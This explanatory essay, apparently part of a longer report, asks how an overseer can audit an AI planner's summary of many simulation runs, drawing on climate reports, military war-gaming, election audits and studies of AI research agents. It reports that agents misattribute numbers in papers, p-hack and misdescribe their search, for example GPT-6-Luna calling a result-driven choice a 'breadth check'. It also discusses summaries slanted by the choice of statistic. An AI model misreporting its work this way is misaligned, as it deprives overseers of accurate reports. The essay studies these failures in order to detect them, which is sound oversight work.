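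The IPCC's likelihood terms would hide the difference between the two reservoir plans, even from a reader who knew exactly what the terms meant. The dam fails in 0.4% of runs under Plan A and 0.02% under Plan B, and the IPCC's term for both is "exceptionally unlikely". That twentyfold difference determines which plan has the lower mean loss. The IPCC's confidence scale would be more useful. A writer could report that the dam failed in 40 of 10,000 runs under Plan A, and add that there is low confidence in this figure as an estimate for the real dam because no one has tested that part of the simulator against real failures.

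### Models that warmed too fast

Before its 2021 report, the IPCC noticed that about a fifth of the latest climate models projected more than 5°C of eventual warming if the CO₂ in the air doubled. That was above the range the IPCC considered very likely, given all the evidence. Some of these "hot" models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. The usual method of averaging all the models with equal weight would therefore have given too high an estimate.

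The authors therefore adjusted the projections of global temperature. They gave more weight to models that reproduced past warming, and combined the results with those of a simpler model that they had matched to their own assessment of the climate's sensitivity. The new estimates were lower than the plain average. The report explained the method and showed the unadjusted results too, so other scientists could see how much difference the adjustment made. The hot models stayed in the public archive, where researchers could still use them to study, for example, what a world 3°C warmer would be like, regardless of when that warming might occur.

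In 2022 Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that many studies were still averaging all the models equally instead of using the adjusted figures. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that temperatures have recently risen much faster than in the scenarios, and that some researchers take this as a sign of a more sensitive climate. If they are right, the adjustment may have given the hot models too little weight.

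The same adjustment could change which plan looks better in the reservoir case. Suppose two river models each supplied half of the runs, and 36 of Plan A's 40 dam failures came from one that exaggerates past floods. If the models' results are otherwise similar, dropping that model cuts Plan A's failure rate to 0.08% and its mean loss from 11.62 to about 5.2. Plan B's mean loss would stay close to 8, so Plan A would now be the better choice. There may be good reasons to drop the model, but an overseer who sees only the adjusted figures can't tell whether the change was sound or was chosen because it favors Plan A. The page should include both sets of figures and the reason for the change.

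### From climate reports to a planner's page

Climate science's habit of separating choices from chance also suits an AI planner. The run log already records how often each kind of outcome occurred, so the case for withholding probabilities applies only to things the planner never varied, such as whether a town downstream will evacuate when told to. The summary can state those as conditions without inventing a number. Van Vuuren and colleagues do this when they call their scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate change does no damage to society, an assumption that matters most for the high scenario.

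The way climate scientists correct their mistakes is much harder to copy. Their scenarios are few and public. Work on the new set began with a meeting in June 2023. Van Vuuren and colleagues then set up an advisory group of about 80 people and put the design through two rounds of comments before the journal's public review. Even in a field this public, more than eight years passed between the paper that called RCP8.5 a business-as-usual case and the comment in *Nature* that challenged the phrase.

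A planner might produce 10,000 runs in an afternoon for one overseer, who reads about them once. No rival scientist will dispute individual runs in a journal, and the overseer will probably decide before anyone has time to challenge how the summary describes them. If the summary calls a season "typical" or "the worst case", it therefore has to define the term and give the number of similar runs beside it from the start.

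## How do military staffs brief a commander on possible outcomes?

Like the reservoir overseer, military commanders have to choose between a few plans after a short briefing on how each might turn out. The American armed forces follow a fixed procedure, called joint planning, for operations that involve more than one service. The U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* for the 2023 academic year describes it in detail. The college has since published an *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026).

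### From many possibilities to one recommendation

A course of action is a candidate plan for the commander's own side or a way the enemy may act. The staff first develops several friendly courses and drops any that fails one of five tests. A course must be suitable (it accomplishes the mission), feasible (the force has the means), acceptable (the result is worth the risk), distinguishable (it differs enough from the others) and complete (it covers who, what, where, when, how and why). The commander then approves, changes or combines courses, and decides which enemy courses the staff should test them against first.

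The staff then war-games each friendly course of action separately, often in rounds of action, reaction and counteraction. A red cell, drawn from the intelligence staff, plays the enemy, and a few senior officers settle disputes. Someone records the decisions the commander would face, the shortages that appeared and the points where the plan might need an alternative.

These war games take a lot of people and usually several days, so a staff can't play many of them. Pairing three friendly courses of action with two enemy ones already requires six games, and each will probably be played only once. If a plan would fail in 20% of plays, a single game has an 80% chance of missing the failure.

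The staff then scores the courses of action against a list of criteria and picks one to recommend. The decision briefing covers the comparison, the war game results, the state of the force and the assumptions behind the plans. According to the handbook, the commander should also hear dissenting views at this briefing. Afterwards the commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or chooses something else.

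### How the weights pick the winner

Staffs often compare courses of action in a table that ranks them on each criterion. First place scores 1, second place scores 2, and the lowest total wins. To make a criterion count for more, the staff multiplies its scores by a weight.

Army Chemical Review (2016) shows how easily weighting the criteria can go wrong. Suppose course A ranks first on the most important criterion and second on the least important, while course B does the opposite. First place scores 1, second place scores 2, and the lowest total wins. Doubling the scores on the most important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A wins. But an officer may reason that low numbers are good and so double the scores on the least important criterion instead. A then gets 5 and B gets 4, so B wins.

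Even a staff that applies its weights properly can rank either plan first, depending on the weights it chooses. The next table ranks the two reservoir plans on three criteria, first with equal weights and then with the dam's scores tripled.

| Criterion | Plan A, equal weights | Plan B, equal weights | Plan A, dam × 3 | Plan B, dam × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland stays dry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
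| Streets stay dry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dam holds | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Total (lower is better) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Plan A wins with equal weights, the plans tie at 6 if the dam counts twice, and Plan B wins if it counts three times. The choice of criteria also affects how much each concern counts. Farmland and streets both measure flooding, so listing them separately counts flooding twice. Merging them into one criterion would turn Plan A's win under equal weights into a tie.

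Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. Plan A ranks second on dam safety with 40 failures to Plan B's 2, and it would still rank second with 3 failures.

The U.S. Army War College handbook sensibly tells staffs to settle the criteria and weights before comparing courses of action, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite. It also says staffs should not treat the comparison as pure arithmetic and should explain why they prefer one course. Neither rule restores the lost counts, so a commander who sees only the totals can't tell a narrow advantage from a twentyfold one.

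### Two enemies out of many

Planners usually test each friendly course of action against the enemy's most likely course and its most dangerous one, as Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* teaches. This is reasonable because they can play only a few games. The most likely course shows the staff what to prepare for, and the most dangerous one reveals plans that work only if the enemy acts as expected.

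Staffs brief the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action without probabilities, and "most likely" means only that no other single course is likelier. Suppose the enemy has five options with chances of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. There is a 70% chance that the enemy will not take the most likely one. If the most dangerous option is the one with a 10% chance, the staff has prepared for two courses with a combined chance of 40%.

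In the reservoir example, the weather corresponds to the enemy. The most common kind of season is calm, and the two plans do equally well in it. The most dangerous kind has an extreme storm, in which the dam usually fails under Plan A but seldom under Plan B. An overseer who saw only these two cases would choose Plan B without learning that Plan A does better in 2,700 other seasons. The overseer would still choose Plan B if a dam failure had a loss of 1,000, which would give Plan A the lower mean loss.

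Staffs can also misjudge the enemy by assuming it is like them. Marine Corps training staff warned in Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* (2002) against assuming that the enemy thinks or fights like Marines, or shares their values. Scribner and Terhune, in *EMLCOA 2.0*, argue that the Corps' teaching invites this mistake, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. New officers learn to "turn the map around" and ask what they would do in the enemy's place, so they tend to predict what a Marine would do.

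Scribner and Terhune gave 23 second lieutenants a map exercise about a guerrilla squad near two bridges. Nearly all described the same enemy, which sat on one hill overlooking the north bridge, kept a quarter of its men on guard and would withdraw after losing a quarter of the squad. These were habits from the lieutenants' own training. All 23 had chosen their plan of attack before they described the enemy, and the enemy they imagined was in an ideal position for that attack.

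The lieutenants then repeated the exercise, this time writing in the first person as the guerrilla leader. They had to make the Marines fail in the least predictable way they could think of. Almost all of them blew up the north bridge immediately, because the Marines needed it and the guerrillas didn't. Others set ambushes at landing zones or lit fires to blind night-vision equipment.

This is good evidence that the usual method narrows people's thinking, but weaker evidence for its replacement, because the same people did the exercise twice and nobody compared their answers with what real guerrillas did. The new method also pushes the most likely course towards the most dangerous one. Scribner and Terhune accept that because, they argue, an enemy fighting for its life will do its utmost to win. But it means the commander may get two versions of the worst case and no description of the ordinary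 one.

### "A fair chance"

When people warn against vague probability words, they usually cite the Bay of Pigs. On 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy's defence secretary that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who had led the evaluation, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that "fair" had meant odds of about 30 to 70 (*Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story*, 1979). About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

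The documents from 1961 complicate this story. The Chiefs' phrase described a landing near the town of Trinidad, which Kennedy rejected as too conspicuous. In March the Chiefs judged the Bay of Pigs the best of three alternatives, but less likely to succeed than Trinidad. They had also written in their February paper that ultimate success would depend on a large uprising or further forces. Some of the estimates were also numerical. According to the inquiry that General Maxwell Taylor led after the defeat, a military team that inspected the exiles' preparations put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15, and warned that without surprise a single armed aircraft could sink most of the invasion force.

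The 30% figure is one officer's recollection, published 18 years later, and it refers to a plan that nobody carried out. The Chiefs' staff had a number in mind but gave their readers a word that can easily mean "fairly good", though a clearer phrase might not have stopped the invasion.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. A 1951 intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but the colleagues who had agreed on the wording gave him figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

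American intelligence agencies now share a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its 2015 version gives two sets of words for each range of probability:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
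| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Thirty per cent would be "unlikely" on this scale, which is much harder to misread than "a fair chance". Like the IPCC, the directive separates likelihood from confidence, but it also forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader may remember only "high" and "attack".

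The same word can mean different probabilities in different fields. "Likely" means 55–80% on this scale but at least 66% in the climate reports. Like the climate terms, this scale can't distinguish the two reservoir plans' rates of dam failure, because both are below its lowest value of 1%.

### A war game that started again

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with troops in the field. Blue represented the United States, and Red represented an enemy in the Persian Gulf. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, struck first with missiles and small boats, and in the simulation sank 16 to 19 Blue ships (accounts differ), including an aircraft carrier. The exercise's controllers restored the sunken ships and continued. They later restricted what Red could do, for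 example by making it switch on air-defence radars that Blue could then destroy, and Blue won the exercise.

There was a decent argument for the reset, since thousands of people were taking part and stopping near the start would have left most of what the command wanted to test untested. Van Riper objected mainly to the restrictions that followed and to the use of the result to support the command's new ideas about warfare.

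The command's own report largely supports his point. It describes Red's free play as "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and acknowledges that the scripting ensured Blue's victory. A summary of Millennium Challenge that said only "Blue achieved its objectives" would have been true, but its readers would not have learned about the only part in which Red could fight freely. A planner that restarts a simulation after a bad result creates the same kind of omission unless it also counts the abandoned run.

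### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a better account of repeated games. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and grouped the results by the assumptions used. In the base case, which used the assumptions they considered most likely, China failed to conquer the island in all three games. Under optimistic assumptions the invasion collapsed sooner. Pessimistic assumptions led to longer and bloodier wars, some of which ended in stalemate, and China won when Taiwan fought alone.

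This arrangement lets the reader see what the result depends on. The researchers could name conditions for a successful defence, including Taiwanese resistance and American use of bases in Japan. They also varied technical assumptions, such as whether a certain long-range missile could hit ships at sea, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can look at the games that changed it. They also reported plainly that winning meant losing dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

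Its main finding, that the defenders won in "most scenarios", doesn't give a probability of victory, because the researchers chose how many games to play under each set of assumptions. Ten more games with Taiwan alone would have lowered the share of victories without making Taiwan any weaker. Visit counts in a tree search aren't probabilities of success either, for the same reason. The results within each set of assumptions are more informative, although three games are too few to show how much luck matters.

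### AI tools for planning staffs

Since 2025 the American military has been testing AI at several points in this process. The most ambitious is Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building for commands in the Pacific and Europe. It is meant to draft plans, play out courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific Command would use it that May in Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps certify the command's units as ready for combat. The Army's experimental COA-GPT is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

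The Air Force has published the clearest numbers, from a series of trials called DASH. In the second trial, according to the U.S. Department of War, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the solutions were about as accurate as people's. Each system therefore produced about 300 solutions per problem, so a person or a program has to choose the few that a commander sees. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the enthusiastic official release with an officer's more measured account.

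In the third trial, 97% of the best system's courses of action were viable, and systems took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses were viable, according to Nellis Air Force Base. This compares the best machine with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) more carefully reported that at least one of the algorithms had beaten the humans. Luck probably doesn't explain a 49-point gap, but a commander about to use one of the other systems would want that system's score. "Viable" also means only that a course could work, and the percentages don't measure how often it would.

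A staff college exercise on 12 November 2025 came closer to summarising many runs. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, an account by participants in Small Wars Journal, describes how 32 officers used a language model to judge each turn of a Pacific war game. Groups with the model completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without it completed two at most. After each turn, the model returned 800 to 1,200 words, with a narrative, fuel levels, new positions and tables of losses. A table might give average losses of 25% of friendly surface ships per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5%.

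According to the article, each turn included hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations, and the nine turns were equivalent to 900. It doesn't explain what program ran the iterations. A language model can write an average and a standard deviation without simulating anything, and a commander couldn't tell the resulting table from one based on real simulations. The output template also had entries such as "confidence: High (75–100%)", which mix up confidence and likelihood, two things that Directive 203 keeps separate. The officers caught some errors themselves. They repeatedly made the enemy deadlier because the model had underestimated the enemy's missile salvos.

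Another experiment at the college found a similar tilt and part of its cause. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and two students, reports that a prompt listing every friendly action in detail skewed results towards the friendly side. The officers found the results more realistic when a shorter prompt gave only the main effort and key tasks. The wording of a prompt can therefore bias the simulated events before anyone summarises them.

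In one turn of that game, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy ones, and the model left the friendly force with 75% of its combat power. The officers thought this too optimistic. The model's explanation was that air support and artillery were fully available, whereas the officers had assumed, without noticing, that both would have little effect. They ran the turn again with different assumptions:

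| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This shows only that the model followed the tables the participants had given it. They took it as proof that the model's logic was sound, but nobody had tested those tables against real combat. The more useful finding is that "75%" meant very little until someone stated the assumption behind it.

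Reading a machine's proposal first can also stop people from noticing its flaws. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, another Scale AI system, for a plan. The team took half an hour to realise that the plan ignored limits on resources, and even then one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the AI.

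Scale AI writes that senior leaders lack credible proof of which tools improve planning. This admission is more convincing because the company sells these tools. It wants every major war game that uses AI to compare staffs that have AI with staffs that don't. Published results so far mostly concern speed, viability and the number of risks staffs identified.

### Which safeguards survive without a staff

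Several of the military's habits would work just as well when an AI does the planning. Stating assumptions may work better, because an AI planner can change one and rerun the simulation in minutes, as the officers did with artillery. It is easy to write a rule that requires a dangerous case, and a run log can show how often that case occurred, which the military version lacks. The planner's developers can also fix the criteria and weights before the first run. The Air Force's new war-gaming system, WarMatrix, already captures decisions, evidence and analytical outputs, according to Air Combat Command, so keeping this kind of record is practical at scale.

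The military practice of assigning people to argue against a plan works for AI plans only if the dissenter is independent of the planner. A red cell is useful because its members have a different job from the people who wrote the plan, and want the plan to fail. A second copy of the planner's model might object to very little. The 23 lieutenants had identical training and came up with nearly identical enemies, and copies of one model have even more in common. A red team for an AI planner therefore needs people or a different model, and the freedom to run its own simulations.

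Other safeguards depend on the commander knowing the staff. A commander can sit in on the war game, notice that the logistics officer looks unhappy, and ask why. Officers also answer for their advice and live with its results. Wilcox and Metcalf call this owning the problem, and doubt that a commander can get such ownership from a machine. Even a phrase like "a fair chance" may be clear enough between people who have worked together for years, but Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs had not worked together that long.

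Commanders learn over time that one officer's "probably" means 60% and another's means 90%. An overseer could similarly build a record of how accurate a planner's forecasts of flooded farmland are, but not its forecasts of dam failure.

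## How can an overseer check a summary against the run log?

An overseer can check a summary by comparing it with the run log before making a decision, since they can't wait to see whether a real dam fails. We assume for now that the log is complete and accurate, which is a strong assumption if the planner keeps the log itself.

If the log has a column for how each run ended, an overseer can count the outcomes of all 10,000 runs of Plan A with a few lines of code, without sampling. The overseer needs a sample only for claims that can't be checked without reading the runs, such as whether the operators had a day's warning, or whether a season with "flooded streets" was really a dam failure. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each run would need about 42 working weeks to read all 10,000.

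### How many runs to read

If a share *p* of the runs has some feature, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that could plausibly have escaped notice:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. An engineer who finds no dam failure in 100 random runs can be 95% confident that the dam fails in less than about 3% of the runs in the log. This bound is of little use for Plan A, where the true figure is 0.4%. The engineer would need to check about 750 random runs to have a 95% chance of finding one of Plan A's failures, which would take three working weeks.

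The engineer can do much better by sampling more often from the runs that are likely to matter. Code can pick out stormy seasons from the rainfall record, and all 40 of Plan A's failures are among the 400 runs with a severe or extreme storm.

| How the engineer draws runs | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing a dam failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | About 750 |
| Half from the 400 stormy runs, half from the rest | 58 |
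| In proportion to each run's recorded loss | 3 |

If some runs are more likely to be sampled than others, the overseer needs to weight the results. The 58 draws would typically include three dam failures, which without weighting would suggest that the dam fails in about 5% of runs. Each of the 29 stormy runs in the sample represents about 14 runs in the log, while each of the others represents about 331. The three failures therefore represent about 41 runs in 10,000, which is close to the true failure rate. In general, if run *i* has probability *qᵢ* of being selected on each of *n* draws, its weight is 1/(*nqᵢ*).

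Drawing by loss is efficient because dam failures account for 69% of Plan A's total loss. Thirty such draws would estimate the number of failures with a standard error of about 5, compared with about 23 for 750 random draws. But they would include only about two seasons without flooding, so they would be nearly useless for checking the 82% figure. They would also almost never include a dam failure that the program had mistakenly recorded with a loss of 1. Some of the draws should therefore ignore the recorded loss.

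Financial auditors have the same problem, since it takes a person a long time to check a transaction and errors in large ones matter more. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) pick transactions at random, with chances proportional to their value. If an AI system can reliably predict which transactions are wrong, the chances are instead proportional to the value times the predicted error. If nobody knows how good the predictions are, a second version relies on them only as far as they have matched the transactions checked so far. In simulations, both kinds of prediction reduced the number of transactions an auditor had to check.

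Shekhar and colleagues also imagine someone who knows every error and wants to prove the total to an observer by revealing as few entries as possible. If they pick the entries by a fixed rule, the observer has reason to doubt the total until nearly all of them are revealed, so they have to draw the entries at random. The same is true when a planner offers sample runs as proof of its summary, and the overseer's staff should be the ones to draw those runs.

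### When to stop reading

Risk-limiting election audits have a rule for when a checker can stop. Officials read randomly drawn paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The limit is often 5%. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 American states already use such audits. Texas began its first in November 2026, on a Senate race with a 12-point margin that nobody had formally disputed.

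These audits differ from a spot check in their rule for stopping. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that an audit of a fixed percentage of ballots doesn't keep the risk below any chosen level, because a close race needs a larger sample than a landslide.

In BRAVO, the simplest method, the engineer draws runs at random and keeps a running score, starting at 1. Suppose the claim on a page is that Plan A avoids flooding in most seasons (82%). Each run without flooding multiplies the score by 0.82/0.5, or 1.64, and each run with flooding multiplies it by 0.18/0.5, or 0.36. The engineer accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. If Plan A avoided flooding in only half of the runs or fewer, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The audit can end after seven draws if none of those runs had flooding, and it would typically take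 about 14.

Claims about the dam take longer to check. The same method needs about 1,300 draws to confirm that the dam fails in less than 1% of runs. The actual rate is just under 0.5%, so confirming that it is below 0.5% takes about 28,000 draws, which saves the engineer little or no work compared with reading the whole log.

An engineer who prefers an estimate with a margin of error can use a confidence sequence, as *RiLACS* (2021) does. This is a series of intervals, updated after each draw, with a 95% probability that every interval in the series contains the true value. The engineer can therefore check the interval after every draw and stop the audit as soon as one lies entirely within the range stated on the page. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow this, because each additional check adds another chance of stopping on an interval that misses the true value.

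Auditors can check far fewer ballots if they compare each one with the machine's own record of it. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that if auditors only tally the ballots they draw, the sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the sample. If they compare each ballot with its record, halving the margin only doubles the sample. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, comparing individual ballots requires around 1,200 ballots, while comparing whole batches requires more than 500,000. Stark gives similar figures for a presidential election in California, with about 70 ballots for the first method and 26,700 for the second.

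A planner's log suits the method that takes less work, because the engineer can compare each sampled run with the outcome the planner assigned it. Plan B's total loss over 10,000 runs is 34,300 lower than Plan A's, and a single misclassified run can change a total by at most 1,999, so at least 18 of the 20,000 runs would have to be misclassified for Plan A to be better. About 3,300 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 18. If water-level records show that any hidden dam failures must be among Plan B's 798 street floods, about 130 draws from those runs are enough.

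Code can also count the runs in a log almost instantly, whereas election auditors need a trustworthy count of the ballots in each batch before they start. In Fuller and colleagues' model, getting that count takes 95% to 99% of the total time in large states at moderate margins.

But an audit can only test claims that someone has stated. If a summary never mentions the dam, every sentence in it may pass, yet the engineer will have checked nothing about the dam. In an election, the law fixes the question in advance. Similarly, before seeing the summary, the overseer has to list the claims to audit, such as which plan has the lower mean loss and how often the dam fails.

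### Tracing a number to its run

A summary can also attach a correct number to the wrong thing. For example, it might say that the dam fails in 0.02% of runs under Plan A, when a search of the log shows that 0.02% is Plan B's failure rate.

Mistakes of this kind are common in the research papers that AI agents write. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the papers from *Into the Unknown*, most of which had failed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, and 211 of these were results rather than settings. The agents' files supported 158 of the results as the papers described them. Another 47 existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source. After adjustment for the sampling method, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real but misattributed.

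Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is almost worthless, because this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. In another, it credited its own method with the baseline's score. In a third, it gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum computation needs, when the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

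Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source. It contains no language model and works in four steps:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how well the words around the number match the entry's label and file name.
3. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.8749 they include 0.8747 and 0.8751.
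4. It certifies the number if the score passes a threshold and beats the score of every decoy.

The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

where *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words attached to the entry. It rises with the number of shared words and falls if the entry has a long, generic label that would match almost anything. One agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. Another reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just under the threshold of 0.12, so the checker didn't certify it.

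Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is a reason for a person to check the result, not evidence of an error. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had. The table covers the 129 results the researchers hadn't used for tuning.

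| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere | 94 | 33 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and language model agree | 51 | 1 |

The two methods work well together. The checker can settle what it can, using almost no resources, and the model can sort the rest for human review.

The checker would need changes before it could help the reservoir overseer. It ignores whole numbers, because in research papers they are mostly counts and dates, and its evaluation left out numbers with only one significant digit. So it would skip the summary's most important figure, whether the writer put "40 of 10,000" or "0.4%". A simpler remedy, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend, is to have code insert each number from the result files so that nobody retypes it. Each figure could then link to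 the calculation behind it, though neither measure would reveal what the summary left out.

### Repeating the work

Checking a reported analysis doesn't show whether the agent chose it because of its result. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can be restarted with no memory of the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) use this in *Inference After Coding Agents* to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results.

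Their method corrects a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is 0.05 or less. That standard assumes they chose the analysis before looking at the data, but these agents hardly ever do so.

After the agent has reported an analysis, the researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. This takes very little time. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the *p*-value is at least as small as the original, and the rest. Then they restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with its original instructions and no memory of the first attempt, and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If it does so in a share *a*₁ of the favourable subsamples and *a*₀ of the others, the corrected value is

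$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

An agent that pays no attention to the results has *a*₁ equal to *a*₀, and the *p*-value stays as it was.

In one application, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna studied whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. It tried six measures of support and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, with a *p*-value of 0.0123. In its log, it called the search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". When restarted, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. It was therefore 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall. Adjusting for this raises the *p*-value to 0.0299. The finding is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the agent reported.

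Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on simulated trials of an employment programme, after asking the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding". The table shows how often each approach declared a significant effect.

| True effect on employment | Agent's own report | After correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
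| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The agent's reports were useless for telling real effects from chance. The correction solved this problem but missed half of the smaller real effects, so it is better to decide on the analysis in advance whenever possible.

Asking the agent to correct its own result is not an adequate substitute for the replay method. In another application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and adjusted its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. The agent's count also ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data.

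The study also provides evidence on the disputed question of whether a stated belief changes an agent's conclusions. The researchers repeated the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues and got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. Newer models may therefore be harder to sway with a stated belief, though GPT-6-Luna also produced the 98% in the table.

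Replays are slow. An agent can take up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code takes to run, and the 5.1% figure took 640 replays for each dataset. The method also assumes that the agent's code does what it should, that the agent makes choices on a subsample in much the same way as on the full data, and that it describes its own analysis accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call the last assumption "trust your agent", and it is a problem for an overseer who is checking for unfaithful reports.

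If a planner picked the luckiest of 1,000 versions of a plan, an easier check is to have it run the chosen version through 10,000 new seasons and report those results instead. Replays would be more useful for checking how a writer chooses what to include in the summary. Suppose the planner recommends Plan A, and the overseer's staff give the writer many random samples of 250 runs for each plan. About 37% of the samples will contain no dam failure under Plan A, and in those the mean loss will usually be lower for A. In most of the others it will be lower for B. If the writer reports the mean loss mainly when it is lower for A, the writer's choice of statistic depends on the results.

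In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) repeat the work with a different model. The researcher publishes the full procedure, including the prompts, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model. On two tasks with no real effect, about 73% of the prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next. An overseer could likewise settle the instructions for a summary before the model that will write it is released. However, a reservoir operator can't always wait for a new model, and about a quarter of the false effects still appeared on the next model.

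### Testing the page and its writer

A reader test applies the definition of a faithful summary. People who have seen only the page estimate how many of each plan's 10,000 runs ended in each of the four ways, and say which plan has the lower mean loss. Staff then compare the answers with the log. A second group should answer the same questions from the full table of counts. People make mistakes even with perfect information, so only the difference between the two groups' errors comes from the page. With ten readers in each group and ten minutes per reader, the test takes a little over three hours of readers' time.

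SelfReflect, a machine version of this test, works on short factual answers, and experiments with bus forecasts and hurricane tracks tested people in similar ways. An AI reader could test every draft cheaply, but it might notice half a sentence about the dam that a tired official would miss. Writers may learn to answer only the questions they expect, so staff should draw some questions at random from a longer list after the writers finish the page.

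To find omissions, an overseer can have a second writer summarize the log without seeing the first summary. Staff then look into every important point that appears in only one of the two. If each writer leaves out the dam 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will leave it out only 4% of the time. If both writers are copies of one model with the same habits, the figure could stay close to 20%.

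The closest evidence on using a second model as a check comes from grading rather than summarising. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of the agents' papers for integrity. Repeated gradings by the same model agreed on at least 93% of the individual criteria, while the two models agreed on 82%. The second model passed 12 papers and the first passed 6. Using a different model therefore reveals far more disagreement than regrading with the same one, but it doesn't show which model is right, and the researchers didn't settle that. When two summaries of a run differ, an overseer can often settle the difference by checking the log. This takes one more model run and the time to look up the differences. The model writing the second summary needs the log, since Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor with only the finished paper did no better than chance.

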